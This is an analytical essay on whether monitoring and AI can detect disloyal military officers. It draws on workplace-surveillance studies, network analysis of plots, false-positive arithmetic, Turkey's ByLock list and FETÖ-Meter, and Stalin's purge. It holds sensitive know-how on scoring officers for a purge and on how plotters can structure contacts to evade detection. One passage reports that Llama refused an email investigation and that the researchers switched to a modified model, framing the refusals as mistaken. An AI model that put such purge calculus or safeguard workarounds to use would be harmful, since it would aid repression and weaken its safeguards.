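Surveys of workers give lower figures than surveys of managers. A European Commission survey of more than 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025 found that 37 per cent had their working hours tracked and 36 per cent had their arrivals and departures monitored, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 17 per cent of workers said a computer program monitored their performance to some or a large extent. Part of the gap is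 probably because managers can truthfully report a tool that covers only one department, and workers may not know about everything their employer records.

### Whether monitored people behave better

Two papers combine the results of many studies of electronic monitoring at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 samples with 17,512 people, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 70 samples. The table shows how strongly monitoring correlated with three outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

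| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |

The first column comes from a preliminary version of Ravid and colleagues' *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023). Neither group found a clear overall improvement in performance, and both found more stress. The effects are small. Even the largest figure in the table, 0.19, would account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in stress.

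These averages combine kinds of monitoring that had different results. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between monitoring and performance on assigned tasks when employers monitored for safety or record-keeping, a category that includes police body cameras. When employers gave no reason for the monitoring, the correlation was −0.05, too close to zero to count as an effect. A ministry that monitored its officers without telling them why would most resemble this second group of employers.

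Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive work behaviour, such as loafing, wasting an employer's resources or humiliating colleagues, among monitored employees, with a correlation of 0.09. This result is based on only 11 samples, in which employees reported on themselves or their colleagues. All but one of the studies took place outside the laboratory, so the correlation could also arise because employers install monitoring where staff already break rules.

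In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) tested whether monitoring itself causes misbehaviour. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones were more likely to ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. They then ran an experiment in which another 200 employees did a series of tasks and had an opportunity to cheat. They told half of these employees that they were under electronic surveillance, and that half was more likely to cheat. The article that EQ Consultants reposted is the researchers' own summary of this work.

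Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do. In their studies, monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for the participants' behaviour. Monitored people cheated less if they felt fairly treated. The researchers varied how fair the treatment was by changing how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the money they had been promised.

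MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an older experiment at a telemarketing company that had the opposite result. Callers earned bonuses for exceeding their pledge targets, and the company deducted any pledges it could not confirm. The company then manipulated the number of bad calls it reported to callers so that it seemed to be checking less than it was. Cheating increased, although a substantial number of callers stayed honest. Callers' behaviour changed because of how much checking they believed there was, which supports the idea that monitoring can deter people even when it detects little.

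The two results are compatible if monitoring works best against specific acts that an employer can detect and punish. The callers lost money for each bad pledge the company reported. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter theft by restaurant workers, for example. If so, monitoring could deter officials from copying secret files but might make them more likely to arrive late or work slowly, which is harder to prove.

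### Employees can quit

Some of the employees who most resent being monitored leave for other jobs, so studies of current employees don't include them. Soldiers who walk out are deserters, so many armed soldiers who resent being monitored stay in the army.

Penalties are also much milder in ordinary workplaces. An employer can dismiss someone or withhold a bonus, but a dictator can imprison an officer and punish his family. Fear might therefore restrain an officer far more than it restrained the people in Thiel's experiment, and workplace studies could understate how well monitoring deters disloyalty. They could also understate the resentment it causes. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in real workplaces but none in laboratories. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, a task that had no bearing on their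 careers.

Most of these studies measure everyday conduct, such as how many records someone enters correctly in an hour. A ruler may care more about what one colonel does on one night, and an average over thousands of office workers gives little information about that.

### Predicting which shops will unionise

A union drive is probably the closest workplace equivalent to a coordinated refusal. Each worker takes a risk by speaking up and needs to know that others will join, so an employer who opposes the union has a reason to detect the drive early.

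Whole Foods, a supermarket chain that Amazon owns, tried to predict which of its stores might unionise. Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* summarises documents that Business Insider saw in 2020. The company gave each of its 510 stores a risk score based on more than two dozen measures, including employee "loyalty", staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to a human resources tipline and distance from a union office. It also tracked local unemployment and poverty. Thalen's *Whole Foods using ‘heat map tool’ to track potential unionization at stores* reports that the company's data appeared to link lower diversity with a higher risk. The stated purpose was to send resources to high-risk stores and deal with problems early.

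Scoring a store for its risk of unionizing is easier than scoring each employee, because the company doesn't have to work out which cashiers want a union. A ruler could similarly rank regiments by their risk of disloyalty, based on late pay, desertions and the regions their soldiers come from, and keep the riskiest ones away from the capital.

We can't tell from this whether the map worked. To test it, we would need the scores from before each union drive and a record of what the company did about them. If managers visited a high-risk store, settled some complaints and no union formed, the score may have been wrong, or the managers may have prevented a union. A ruler who transfers every suspicious officer has the same problem, because he never learns which of them would have rebelled. In January 2025 workers at a Whole Foods store in Philadelphia voted by 130 to 100 to join a union, but we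 can't use that result to judge the map without knowing the store's earlier score.

In a hypothetical year when ten of the 510 stores had a union drive, if the 51 stores with the highest scores included six of them, the map would have a recall of 60 per cent and a precision of 12 per cent, six times the base rate. The company would lose little by talking to staff at the 45 high-scoring stores that had no drive, but a ruler who disarmed 45 loyal regiments to stop six disloyal ones would badly weaken his own army.

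Amazon also planned a broader system. Recode, a technology news site, described an 11-page internal memo from February 2020 that asked for staff and money to map about 40 sets of data. Around half concerned unions or employee issues, including where unions had local chapters and how their grant money moved. Amazon said the programme covered outside events that could affect its employees, such as storms and power cuts, and did not single out unions. Employees found the memo after they noticed an unfamiliar email address subscribed to dozens of internal mailing lists, and they passed the memo around the company. Monitored staff can therefore discover and expose the monitoring, at least where they don't risk prison for it.

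Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the US labour relations board, told Recode that openly watching union activity can be illegal even if managers threaten nobody, because workers will infer that union supporters will suffer. A ruler who openly monitors his officers would also want them to infer that the disloyal will suffer.

But identifying an organiser may not be enough to stop the organising. In March 2020 Amazon fired Christian Smalls, who had led a protest at its Staten Island warehouse. The company told Computer Weekly that he had broken social-distancing rules and put others at risk. Amazon could not jail him, as a dictator probably would have, and he went on to organise a union from outside the company. In April 2022 the warehouse's workers voted for it by 2,654 to 2,131.

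### The Environmental Protection Agency

Companies rarely monitor their staff for political loyalty, but in April 2025 the US government was accused of doing so. According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was introducing AI to monitor employees. The AI would look for language hostile to Donald Trump or Musk in programs such as Microsoft Teams. Two people with knowledge of the matter described these conversations, and a third gave a similar account. One recalled a manager warning, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

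Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using the software. After the story came out, the EPA said it was looking at AI to make the agency more efficient, but denied using it in the personnel decisions it was making with DOGE. It did not say whether AI was monitoring employees, so software could still have flagged messages for people to act on. Common Dreams notes that The Guardian and the Crooked Media newsletter also reported the staff's fears, but those reports are better evidence that the warning had spread than that the software existed.

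Finding such messages would be technically easy, but the search would mostly catch people who had not heard the warning or had ignored it. The warning could also have silenced many employees even if no monitoring software existed, much as a fake lie detector can draw out a confession. The EPA had put nearly 600 employees on leave since January, so employees had good reason to take the warning seriously.

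At the end of June 2025, more than 170 EPA employees put their names to a public letter accusing its leadership of ignoring science and undermining the agency's mission. About 100 more signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The agency could identify the named signatories without AI, and within days it put about 140 employees on leave over the letter.

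## Detecting plots among officers from communication records

Officers who plan a coup have to talk to each other, and metadata (records of who communicated with whom, when and where) can show that they talked even if none of their messages were incriminating. Network analysis has helped investigators trace the contacts of people they already suspected. There is much less evidence that it can find a plot before anyone is under suspicion.

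### What a plot looks like in the records

In network analysis, each officer is a node, and a tie connects two officers who have been in contact. A community is a group whose members have many more ties with each other than with outsiders, as the officers of one regiment usually do. Centrality measures how important a node's position is. Degree centrality counts an officer's direct contacts, closeness measures how few steps separate him from everyone else, and betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between other people pass through him.

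A coup needs a few people who command troops in the right places, so a plot might appear in the records as new or oddly timed contact between commanders whose units don't normally work together.

For example, a tank brigade and a guards regiment might each have a commander and two deputies. The three officers in each unit all talk to each other, and both commanders also talk to an operations chief at headquarters. One week the two commanders start calling each other directly.

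| Officer | Direct contacts, before and after | Shortest paths through him, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each commander | 3, then 4 | 8, then 8 |
| Operations chief | 2, then 2 | 9, then 0 |
| Each deputy | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 |

The commanders' scores barely change, but the operations chief is no longer on any path between the units, because the units can now coordinate without headquarters. *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime* warns that betweenness assumes people always use the shortest path, but plotters may take a longer one through a go-between they trust.

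Timing can make the new tie stand out more. Suppose the commanders have averaged one call every ten weeks and now make four in a week. If calls came at random at the usual rate, the chance of four or more would be

P = 1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2 + 0.1³/6),

or about one in 260,000. But an army of 10,000 officers has almost 50 million pairs. If they all called each other at that rate, about 190 pairs a week would look this unusual by chance. Checking only the 200 most important commanders would leave 19,900 pairs and about one such false alarm every 13 weeks. Real calls would produce more, because they bunch together around exercises and emergencies.

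*Bayesian anomaly detection methods for social networks* (2010) describes a method that estimates how often each pair of people is normally in contact, picks out the people whose contacts have become unusual, and analyses the network among them. The paper applies it to ten days of fictional call records from 400 mobile phones.

### Maps drawn after the event

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Krebs (2002) used newspaper reports to draw the best-known map of a real plot. *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* connects the 19 hijackers, starting with those who had lived or trained together. Krebs found only 27 of the 171 possible ties. The average distance between two hijackers was 4.75 steps, and many who boarded the same plane were more than two steps apart. Adding six ties from meetings, such as one in Las Vegas, cut the average to 2.79. The hijackers rarely used these ties, so anyone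 watching their communications would have had only short periods to notice them.

Krebs then added the hijackers' known contacts, which made a network of 37 people. Mohamed Atta, the ringleader, had the most direct contacts, but another hijacker, Nawaf Alhazmi, had the highest betweenness. Krebs cautions that finding one more person or tie can change who ranks highest. The map also includes Lotfi Raissi, an Algerian pilot living in Britain, who has a higher closeness score than 12 of the hijackers. British police held him for almost five months at America's request, and a judge then found no evidence that he was involved in terrorism.

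Krebs could map the hijackers' network because he started with their names. A ministry trying to prevent a coup would have to find the plotters among thousands of other officers. The records also depend on whom investigators chose to watch. *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025) describes a "spotlight" effect, in which some members of a covert network feature more prominently in the data than others, so the missing ties are not random. A general may look central to a plot because the secret police have followed him for longer than the other officers.

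Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) had better evidence, because they studied conspirators who had gone to court. American makers of heavy electrical equipment fixed prices in the 1950s, and in 1961 a judge sent seven executives to jail, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*. Baker and Faulkner reconstructed three of the conspiracies from court documents and sworn testimony. Fixing turbine prices was complicated, so in theory decentralised communication should have worked best, but the turbine conspiracy was the most centralised of the three, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. The strongest predictor of a guilty verdict was how many other conspirators a person dealt with. This may be partly because more people could then testify against him.

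### Secrecy and efficiency

Plotters who talk more can coordinate better but leave more for investigators to find. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, used game theory to work out which network best balances coordination and secrecy. If every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best network is either a star, in which everyone talks only to one organiser, or one in which everyone talks to everyone, depending on how likely investigators are to detect a link between two members.

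A plot of six people shows why. Let efficiency be one divided by the average number of steps between two members, and let secrecy be the average share of the group that stays hidden after the police expose one member at random and then detect each of his ties with probability p. Each structure's score is its efficiency multiplied by its secrecy.

| Chance of detecting a tie (p) | Star | Everyone talks to everyone |
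|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 × 0.60 = 0.47 | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.69 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.42 × 1 = 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.37 | 0.17 × 1 = 0.17 |

Once a tie between two plotters is more likely than not to be detected, the plotters do better with a star network, in which each of them communicates only with a central organiser. If AI made ties easier to detect, officers would have a reason to talk less and rely on a single organiser. Their plot would be slower, and it would probably collapse if the police caught him.

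However, an organiser who talks to everyone probably faces an above-average risk. Lindelauf and colleagues find that when exposure depends on a person's position in the network, the best structure can look more like a reinforced ring or a wheel.

Real conspiracies don't follow a single pattern. Ponce and Roldán (2017) found in *How a cartel operates* that a cartel of graphite electrode makers was decentralised and communicated sparingly, unlike the turbine conspiracy. The sociologist Crossley notes that covert groups vary with their circumstances and with how they try to stay secret. Januar and colleagues add that covert networks are not distinctively sparser or denser than other social networks. A ministry therefore can't detect plots just by programming its software to look for one network pattern.

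### Testing whether software can find the members

A fair test would run the software on records from before a plot came to light and check whether it identified the plotters. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Discovery of Threat Networks*, knew of no real data on a covert network with a reliable list of members, so they simulated a network. Their method starts with at least one known or suspected member and spreads suspicion to his contacts, then to theirs. Suspicion fades by a factor of e^(−λt), where t is the time between contacts and λ is the rate of fading. If λ is 0.5 per hour, 37 per cent of the suspicion remains at a contact two hours later.

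One simulation placed a hidden group of 30 in a network of 256 people and gave the software one member's name. The software detected the group very well, but all the group's contacts happened at the same moment, while everyone else's were spread out over time. A standard method that looks for tightly connected communities did poorly when the hidden group had few ties, as careful plotters would. In related simulations, *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) found that detection improved as the group's timing became more coordinated. A plot might therefore be easiest to find just before it begins, when a ruler has little time to react.

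*Deep Learning Criminal Networks* (Ribeiro, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) trained a graph neural network on political corruption scandals in Spain and Brazil up to a given year. This kind of model describes each person partly by the people he is connected to. It then predicted which of the people already implicated would later appear in a scandal together. With the best settings, its predictions were correct about 90 per cent of the time for Spain and 80 per cent for Brazil.

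Half the pairs in these tests were real future partners, which makes the model look better than it is, as with insider-threat detectors. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) points out that real and absent ties are normally very unequal in number. Ten plotters who all knew each other would have 45 ties among the army's 50 million pairs of officers. A model that classified 90 per cent of each kind of pair correctly would find about 40 of those ties but also flag about five million innocent pairs. A ministry could look only at the highest scores, but these tests don't show how many of the plotters' ties would be among them.

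The same researchers also removed ties at random and tested whether the model could restore them. It was 99 per cent accurate for the Spanish corruption network, where everyone involved in the same scandal was tied to everyone else, making missing ties easy to predict. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent for a Brazilian police network whose structure was less repetitive. Everyone in that network was already a criminal or a suspect, so even this task was easier than finding the first suspect in an otherwise loyal regiment.

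More recent work has not produced a comparable test on officers. *Integrative Learning of Dynamically Evolving Multiplex Graphs and Nodal Attributes* (2026) presents a model that estimates hidden relationships and the uncertainty of each. This would help an investigator decide which leads to trust, but the nodes in its terrorism data are 15 organisations, not people. *Garbage in Garbage out* (Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte, 2025) tested methods for choosing which key members to remove to break up four known criminal networks. The leading methods became much less effective when 20 per cent of the data was missing. Simulated changes that hid the leaders also made the centralised networks harder to break up.

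Language models can analyse what officers write as well as whom they contact. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model read the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Like plotters, the couple had a reason to hide their relationship. But we can't tell from one discovery how many other secret relationships the model missed, or how many it would wrongly report in an army. *Scout* (2025) also reports using language models to look for links and odd behaviour in Enron's email. Meta's Llama models often refused because they wrongly classified the investigation as unethical or illegal, so the researchers switched to a modified version of Llama, which a ruler's engineers could also do.

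### How three plots were found or missed

In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and seize power. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had been getting close to the plot's civilian members for months, largely through informers. One informer exposed a circle of critics, which led to the arrest of Helmuth James von Moltke in January. Another had infiltrated a communist group that met two of the plotters, Julius Leber and Adolf Reichwein, and the Gestapo arrested both in early July. But it didn't discover that Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was about to plant a bomb at Hitler's headquarters.

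Stauffenberg's contacts would have looked normal in any communication records, because he was chief of staff of the Reserve Army and calling commanders about Valkyrie was part of his job. Valkyrie was an official plan for using that army against an uprising, and the plotters had adapted it for their coup. Hitler survived Stauffenberg's bomb by chance, and the Gestapo uncovered most of the network afterwards through arrests, interrogations and captured papers.

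Turkey's intelligence service had much better data before the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, but the attempt still surprised the government. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in America, who denied involvement. Turkish officials told Reuters that August that, before the attempt, the service had broken into ByLock, a messaging app they said his followers used, and had identified nearly 40,000 people in the network, including about 600 military personnel.

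The decisive warning came from an army major, who went to the service's headquarters on the afternoon of the coup and reported a plan to seize its chief. The general staff grounded military flights, and the plotters, who had planned to start at three in the morning, began that evening while people were still awake. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said he first heard of the coup from his brother-in-law. ByLock later became important evidence in the purges, but the service had not been able to work out from people's membership in a movement who would move tanks, or when.

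In December 2022 German police arrested 25 people over the Reichsbürger plot, an alleged plan to storm parliament and install an aristocrat, Heinrich XIII Prince Reuss, as head of government. Investigators had come across the group that spring while looking into a separate plot to kidnap the health minister. They then tapped phones and followed suspects for months. The intercepts were valuable once police knew from the other case whom to watch. Several of the alleged leaders were retired officers, including a former paratroop commander, so monitoring only serving soldiers would have missed most of their communications.

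In the German case, the police worked outwards from a known suspect, as Smith and colleagues' software does. AI could have sped this up. It could also have compared the 600 names in Turkey with postings and recent calls, which might have produced a shorter list of officers to watch. The July 1944 plotters would have been harder to find this way, because many of them had official reasons to talk to each other.

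### Why officers are a difficult case

Most officers have innocent reasons to talk to each other. They meet classmates from the military academy, serve on the same staffs and plan joint exercises. Two commanders who suddenly start talking may be preparing a parade, or their children may be getting married. Software could learn to ignore contacts that coincide with scheduled army events, but it would then also miss plotters who met during an exercise.

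Officers also don't need to phone each other. They can talk in a mess or on a firing range, where their phones' locations show only that they were at work together. Two phones that go silent at the same time might be a clue, but armies often ban phones from secure rooms, so this can also happen during ordinary work.

Like refusals, past plots are too rare in most armies to train a model on. Turkey has had more coups than most countries, but its coups don't closely resemble each other. In 1980 the chief of the general staff led the coup and used the normal chain of command. In 2016 the plotters took the chief of the general staff hostage, so a model trained on the 1980 coup would have flagged the wrong people.

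## False positives, and rulers who purge anyway

When disloyalty is rare, most of the detection methods covered so far would flag more loyal officers than disloyal ones. A court might reject such a method for that reason, but a ruler who can dismiss officers without proof may still find its list useful. Whether he should act on it depends on how rare plotters are and how much dismissing a loyal officer would harm him compared with keeping a plotter.

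### How many flagged officers are plotters

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, which is the share of loyal people whom the system flags. In a group of N people, the system flags r × b × N disloyal people and f × (1 − b) × N loyal ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate of how likely something is.

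Suppose 40 of an army's 20,000 officers are plotting a coup, and a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of loyal officers. It would flag 36 plotters and 399 of the 19,960 loyal officers, so only 8 per cent of the 435 people flagged would be plotters. These assumed error rates are better than those of the insider-threat system that combined evidence from several logs, which caught 81 per cent of simulated insiders and wrongly flagged about 4.5 per cent of everyone else.

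If the ruler ran the same system on 20 million citizens, 40 of them plotters, it would again flag 36 plotters, but also about 400,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 11,000 would be a plotter. Few governments could investigate or jail that many people to catch 36. But the 435 flagged officers are about 2 per cent of the officer corps, and a ruler could quickly dismiss them all.

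The system makes errors at the same rate in both cases, but the results differ because one officer in 500 is a plotter, compared with one citizen in 500,000. By watching only people who command troops, the ruler excludes nearly everyone who could not carry out a coup.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian describe "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", in which a ruler must choose between missing real opponents and risking a backlash by punishing innocent people. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and raises about 10,000 false alarms. They argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma, because real threats will remain rare, people will change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials will distort the data they pass upwards.

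Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. The system confined some people by mistake, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against covid controls spread to many cities that November, and Beijing abruptly loosened the controls in December.

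The argument is much weaker for an officer corps. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help a regime identify known individuals in controlled settings and sort leads for human reviewers. An army is such a setting, since the ruler has a file on every officer and knows where each one works. False alarms are also less likely to overwhelm his investigators, because he can investigate 435 people over several months or dismiss them without investigating.

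Part of the dilemma remains, however, because officers who see innocent colleagues punished have weapons and troops. A few hundred mistakes in an army could therefore be more dangerous to a ruler than thousands among civilians.

### When it pays to dismiss someone

Let p be the chance that a particular officer is disloyal, C_miss the cost to the ruler of keeping a disloyal officer, and C_wrong the cost of dismissing a loyal one. Keeping the officer costs p × C_miss on average, and dismissing him costs (1 − p) × C_wrong. Dismissal therefore pays when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_wrong, which rearranges to:

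p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

In the example, p is 36/435, so dismissing the flagged officers is worthwhile if missing a plotter would harm the ruler more than about 11 times as much as a wrongful dismissal. A ruler who expects to die in a successful coup may well think it would. Without the system, p would be only one in 500, and missing a plotter would have to be 499 times as harmful. A system that is wrong about 92 per cent of the people it flags could therefore lead a ruler to carry out a purge he would otherwise have considered wasteful.

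The 8 per cent is an average, though. Officers who only just passed the threshold are less likely to be plotters than those with the highest scores, so the ruler would do better to apply the rule to each score separately. An army can also replace its first hundred dismissed officers fairly easily, but after several thousand dismissals it may have regiments with nobody fit to command them. Once the ruler has removed 36 plotters, the remaining four may be too few to attempt a coup.

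The ruler could also take the milder step of moving the 435 officers to posts where they command nobody. He would lose less than by dismissing them, and would still keep the plotters among them away from troops. But the lower C_wrong makes it worthwhile to act on weaker evidence, so a ruler who considers himself moderate may act against more people.

### Testing the same officers twice

Suppose the ruler gives the 435 officers a second test that also catches 90 per cent of plotters, and dismisses only those who fail both. If the tests make unrelated mistakes, the second will wrongly flag only 2 per cent of the loyal officers whom the first flagged. If their mistakes are correlated, it will flag many of them again.

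| Test | Officers flagged | Plotters among them | Precision | Dismissal pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 435 | 36 | 8% | 11 wrongful dismissals |
| Second test repeats 2% of the false alarms | 40 | 32 | 80% | a quarter of one |
| Second test repeats 25% | 132 | 32 | 25% | 3 |
| Second test repeats 50% | 232 | 32 | 14% | 6 |

Two tests make correlated errors when the same fact misleads both. A loyal officer whose brother is a dissident may have suspicious phone records and also react strongly when a polygraph examiner mentions his family. Two models trained on the same old cases would probably share many mistakes too.

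Two tests can also miss the same plotters. If the ruler gave the second test to everyone who had passed the first, he might find none of the four remaining plotters. A plotter who never discusses politics near a phone is hard to detect with any test that depends on phone records.

### ByLock and the Turkish purge

After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's government set out to remove Fethullah Gülen's followers from the state, relying partly on a list of people who had used the messaging app ByLock. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) explains that officials searched internet companies' records for connections to ByLock's servers, then matched the connections to phone and broadband subscribers. A March 2017 version of the list covered 129,862 users.

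In December 2017 the authorities removed 11,480 people from the list, about 9 per cent of the total, because another app had connected them to ByLock's server without their knowledge. Officials had checked the list against internet companies' records that April, but those records contained the same misleading connections, so the check had not exposed the problem. Ankara's chief prosecutor said he would seek the release of about 1,000 of these people from prison if there was no other evidence against them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara prosecutor demands release of 1,000 FETÖ suspects after Bylock investigation*.

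The 9 per cent includes only mistakes that the authorities found and admitted, so the full error rate could be higher. It also measures only whether someone had used the app, not how many real users had supported a coup.

### The FETÖ-Meter

The navy built a broader system, which scored its officers for signs of loyalty to Gülen. Officials called it the FETÖ-Meter, after FETÖ, the government's name for Gülen's movement. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) describes it as an algorithm in an Excel spreadsheet, designed by Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı. The system was much simpler than modern AI, but it covered at least 810,000 people and drew on data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies.

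An officer who scored 3 points or more faced dismissal. A score from 2 up to 3 meant suspension or dismissal, a score from 1 up to 2 meant a thorough investigation, and anyone below 1 stayed under observation.

| What the record contained | Points |
|---|---|
| The officer used or downloaded ByLock | 4.0 |
| He took part in the coup attempt, or was under suspicion of doing so | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| A relative used or downloaded ByLock | 0.5 to 2.0 |
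| He trained as a general staff officer | 0.15 to 0.7 |
| His superiors gave him high ratings | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| He received an early promotion | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| He served at NATO or in another post abroad | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| He graduated from military school with high grades | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| He married after little or no engagement | 0.05 |

Downloading an app therefore counted for more than taking part in the coup. An officer with the maximum points for general staff training, ratings, promotion, foreign service and grades would score 2.1, enough for dismissal without any link to Gülen. The scoring had some logic, because if Gülenist commanders had promoted their own followers, a fast promotion would be weak evidence of membership. But armed forces also promote good officers quickly, so the system's mistakes would disproportionately affect the officers the navy most needed.

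The scoring also treated correlated facts as separate evidence. A loyal officer from a religious family might have a sister with an account at a Gülen-linked bank, a cousin in a Gülen-linked union and a brother who had used ByLock. The spreadsheet added points for each, even though all three might come from the family's religious background.

By April 2021, Turkey's armed forces had dismissed 21,650 people since the 2016 coup attempt. The military had said that 8,651 soldiers took part in the attempt, including 1,676 privates and 1,224 cadets. Even if all of them were among those dismissed, about 13,000 people who had not taken part also lost their jobs. The government would not count these dismissals as mistakes, because it wanted to remove Gülen's followers whether or not they had joined the coup. Nobody outside the government can say how many of the 13,000 were his followers.

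Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten dismissed naval officers, all living abroad, who denied any connection with Gülen. The officers had an obvious reason to do so, and ten people can't represent the whole purge. Turkut and Yıldız also attribute every military dismissal to the FETÖ-Meter. That can't be right, because the government dismissed more than 1,600 military personnel in July 2016, before the unit that ran the system started work in September. The evidence for the scoring itself is much better, because a pro-government journalist published the scorecard and Yaycı confirmed it was authentic.

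One of the ten said the navy had asked the intelligence service whether he and about 2,000 other officers had used ByLock, then started the process that led to his dismissal before getting the result of this second test. He said the service later reported no trace of the app on his phone. The navy evidently did not consider the system a failure, since the army adopted it too in March 2019 (Al-Monitor, 2019).

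### The Yalçınkaya judgment

A Turkish court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a schoolteacher in Kayseri, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because it found that he had used the messaging app ByLock. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary messaging app and that using it could suggest some connection with Gülen's movement. But the crime required that he knew of the organisation's violent aims and intended to help achieve them. Turkish courts had treated use of the app as proof of all this, regardless of what a person's messages contained, which created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt".

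The Court found by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had violated the ban on punishment without law, and by 16 to 1 that the trial had been unfair (*Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023). The trial was unfair partly because the defence never got access to the raw ByLock data and so could not test its reliability. About 8,500 applications with similar complaints were pending at the time. MLSA, a Turkish legal organisation, reports that the Court later found violations in 2,440 more ByLock cases.

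The judgment depended on the difference between having a connection with Gülen's movement and supporting violence, which also matters for loyalty monitoring. The same list of names could have high precision as a test of connection but low precision as a test of support for violence. A ruler who dismisses everyone on the list treats a connection as if it showed support for violence. The judgment is only a partial obstacle to such a ruler, because it concerned a criminal conviction, which requires more proof than a dismissal.

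### The Red Army in 1937 and 1938

Stalin's purge of the Red Army shows how many officers a ruler can remove even when almost none are plotting against him. In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders for conspiring with Germany, and they were executed within a day. Interrogators had tortured the defendants, and historians have found no good evidence of a plot. The purge eventually removed three of the army's five marshals and 13 of its 15 army commanders.

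The historian Roger Reese estimates that the purge discharged about 34,000 officers and political officers. The army had reinstated roughly a third of them by 1940. Those discharged were probably less than 10 per cent of the officer corps, a much smaller share than older histories claimed, but the losses were heaviest at the top. The secret police forced prisoners to name accomplices, then arrested some of the people they named. If each prisoner's confession leads to two new arrests, one arrest grows to 63 after five rounds, even if the first person was innocent.

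The army then did badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, losing more than 120,000 men to a much smaller enemy, and worse against Germany in 1941. The purge was one reason. Another was that the army roughly tripled in size between 1937 and 1941, which would have left it short of experienced officers anyway. Reese gives this expansion much of the blame, but the purge removed many of the people who could have trained the new officers. Stalin even had to take back some of his victims, including Konstantin Rokossovsky, who was arrested in 1937, released in 1940, and later commanded one of the army groups that defeated the Germans at Stalingrad.

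From Stalin's point of view, the purge may have worked, since no general tried to overthrow him even after the disasters of 1941. But if no general had been plotting in 1937 either, the purge did him enormous harm for very little gain.

### What makes purges dangerous for the ruler

The most visible harm is lost competence. Turkey's air force became so short of pilots after 2016 that the government called former pilots back from civilian jobs. Fear can also change how the remaining soldiers behave. Using Soviet personnel records from the Second World War, Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov found that soldiers from places with more prewar repression were less likely to desert or surrender, but also received fewer medals for bravery. The repression they measured was mostly of civilians, so the result applies only indirectly to purged armies, but it suggests that a frightened army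 may be more obedient and less willing to take initiative.

Fear of a purge can also provoke the coup that the purge was meant to prevent. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in January 1971, when he had reason to think President Milton Obote was about to arrest him. The plotters of Turkey's failed coup in July 2016 may have acted partly because they expected to lose their posts at a promotions meeting in August.

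In the example of 20,000 officers, suppose the list of 435 suspects leaks before the ruler acts. If one in ten of the 399 loyal officers on it joins the plot to save himself, the number of plotters rises from 40 to about 80. The ruler therefore has to act quickly and keep the list secret, which gives the engineers and clerks who can see it considerable power over him.

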